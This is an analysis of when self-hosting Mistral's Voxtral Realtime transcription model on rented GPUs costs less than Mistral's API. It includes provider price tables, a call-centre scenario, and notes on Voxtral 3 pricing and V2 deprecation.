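Self-hosting is cheaper than Mistral's API when the hourly cost of the hardware, divided by the number of audio streams it transcribes at once, is below $0.36. Northflank rents out an RTX PRO 6000, an Nvidia card with 96 GB of memory, for $3.00 an hour, including the processor, system memory and storage. Dividing $3.00 by $0.36 gives 8.3, so the operator must run at least nine streams at once for self-hosting to be cheaper.

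The next table repeats the calculation for other offers, using prices from Northflank's comparison of providers, Baseten's price list, Latitude.sh's *New GPU instance* and CloudPrice.

| Hardware | Price per hour | Streams needed |
|---|---|---|
| T4g, 16 GB, Amazon | $0.42 | 2 |
| L4, 24 GB, Baseten | $0.85 | 3 |
| RTX PRO 6000, RunPod's cheapest | $1.69 | 5 |
| RTX PRO 6000, Northflank | $3.00 | 9 |
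| H100, 80 GB, Baseten | $6.50 | 19 |
| Eight RTX PRO 6000s, Latitude.sh | $15.76 | 44 |

CloudPrice estimates only whether the model fits in the T4g's memory, not whether this older card can keep up with two live streams.

Baseten publishes a configuration for Voxtral Realtime that accepts up to 48 streams on one larger card, the RTX PRO 6000. That number is a setting rather than a measurement, so it is an assumption here. The card should have enough memory, since the weights and 48 full caches take about 62 GB, and Baseten reduces this by halving the decoder's attention window to about five and a half minutes. With 48 streams on Northflank's card, an hour of audio would cost 6 cents, a sixth of the API price.

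A real call centre wouldn't keep every stream busy. With 100 agents on the phone for five hours of an eight-hour shift, about 63 calls run at once on average, so it would need two cards with room for 96. The monthly bill then depends mainly on whether the cards run outside working hours:

| Option | GPU hours | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Two cards, working hours only | 320 | $960 |
| Two cards, day and night | 1,440 | $4,320 |
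| Mistral's API | – | $3,600 |

Self-hosting costs $2,640 a month less than the API if the cards are switched off at night. If they stay on, it costs more than the API, because each card then handles an average of only seven streams, below the break-even point of 8.3. The saving doesn't account for the labor of installing, monitoring and updating the software, which could cancel it out if the work takes more than a few days a month.

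Scribe v3 Live, another alternative to running the model yourself, costs $0.22 an hour. At that price, Northflank's card needs 14 streams to break even, and the call centre's maximum saving falls to $1,240. For most organisations, privacy or independence from a provider is a better reason than cost to run the model themselves.

### Voxtral 3's prices and whether V2 is still on sale

V2's successors cost the same or more. When Mistral launched Voxtral 3 in October, it gave the price of Voxtral Mini Transcribe 3 as $0.0035 a minute, 17% more than V2. In its technical post of 1 December, it gave $0.003. Artificial Analysis listed $3.50 per 1,000 minutes in late November, matching the October price. Mistral may have cut the price since then, or one of its posts may be wrong. For the call centre, the difference between the two prices is $300 a month.

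Voxtral Small Transcribe 3 costs $4.00 per 1,000 minutes, or $0.24 an hour. It costs a third more than V2 but has a much lower error rate in English, so most customers who read their transcripts should find it worth the extra six cents an hour.

Existing customers could probably still use V2 in late November, but it is a poor choice for a new project. On 23 October, three days after the launch of Voxtral 3, Mistral AI still listed V2 and Voxtral Realtime at their original prices. By mid-November, its *Models Overview* placed both under "Deprecated & retired models". That heading doesn't distinguish deprecated models, which usually still work, from retired ones, which don't. Artificial Analysis still listed a current speed for V2 on 24 November, which suggests the service was running.

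Mistral can withdraw a model quickly. Mistral AI's *Changelog* shows that it deprecated a document-reading model on 29 September and retired it the next day. The entries up to 22 October give no retirement date for V2. The replacement isn't final either, since Mistral released all four Voxtral 3 models as a "Public Preview". Mistral AI's *Voice* documentation now covers only Voxtral 3 and directs developers who still use the older models to a migration guide.
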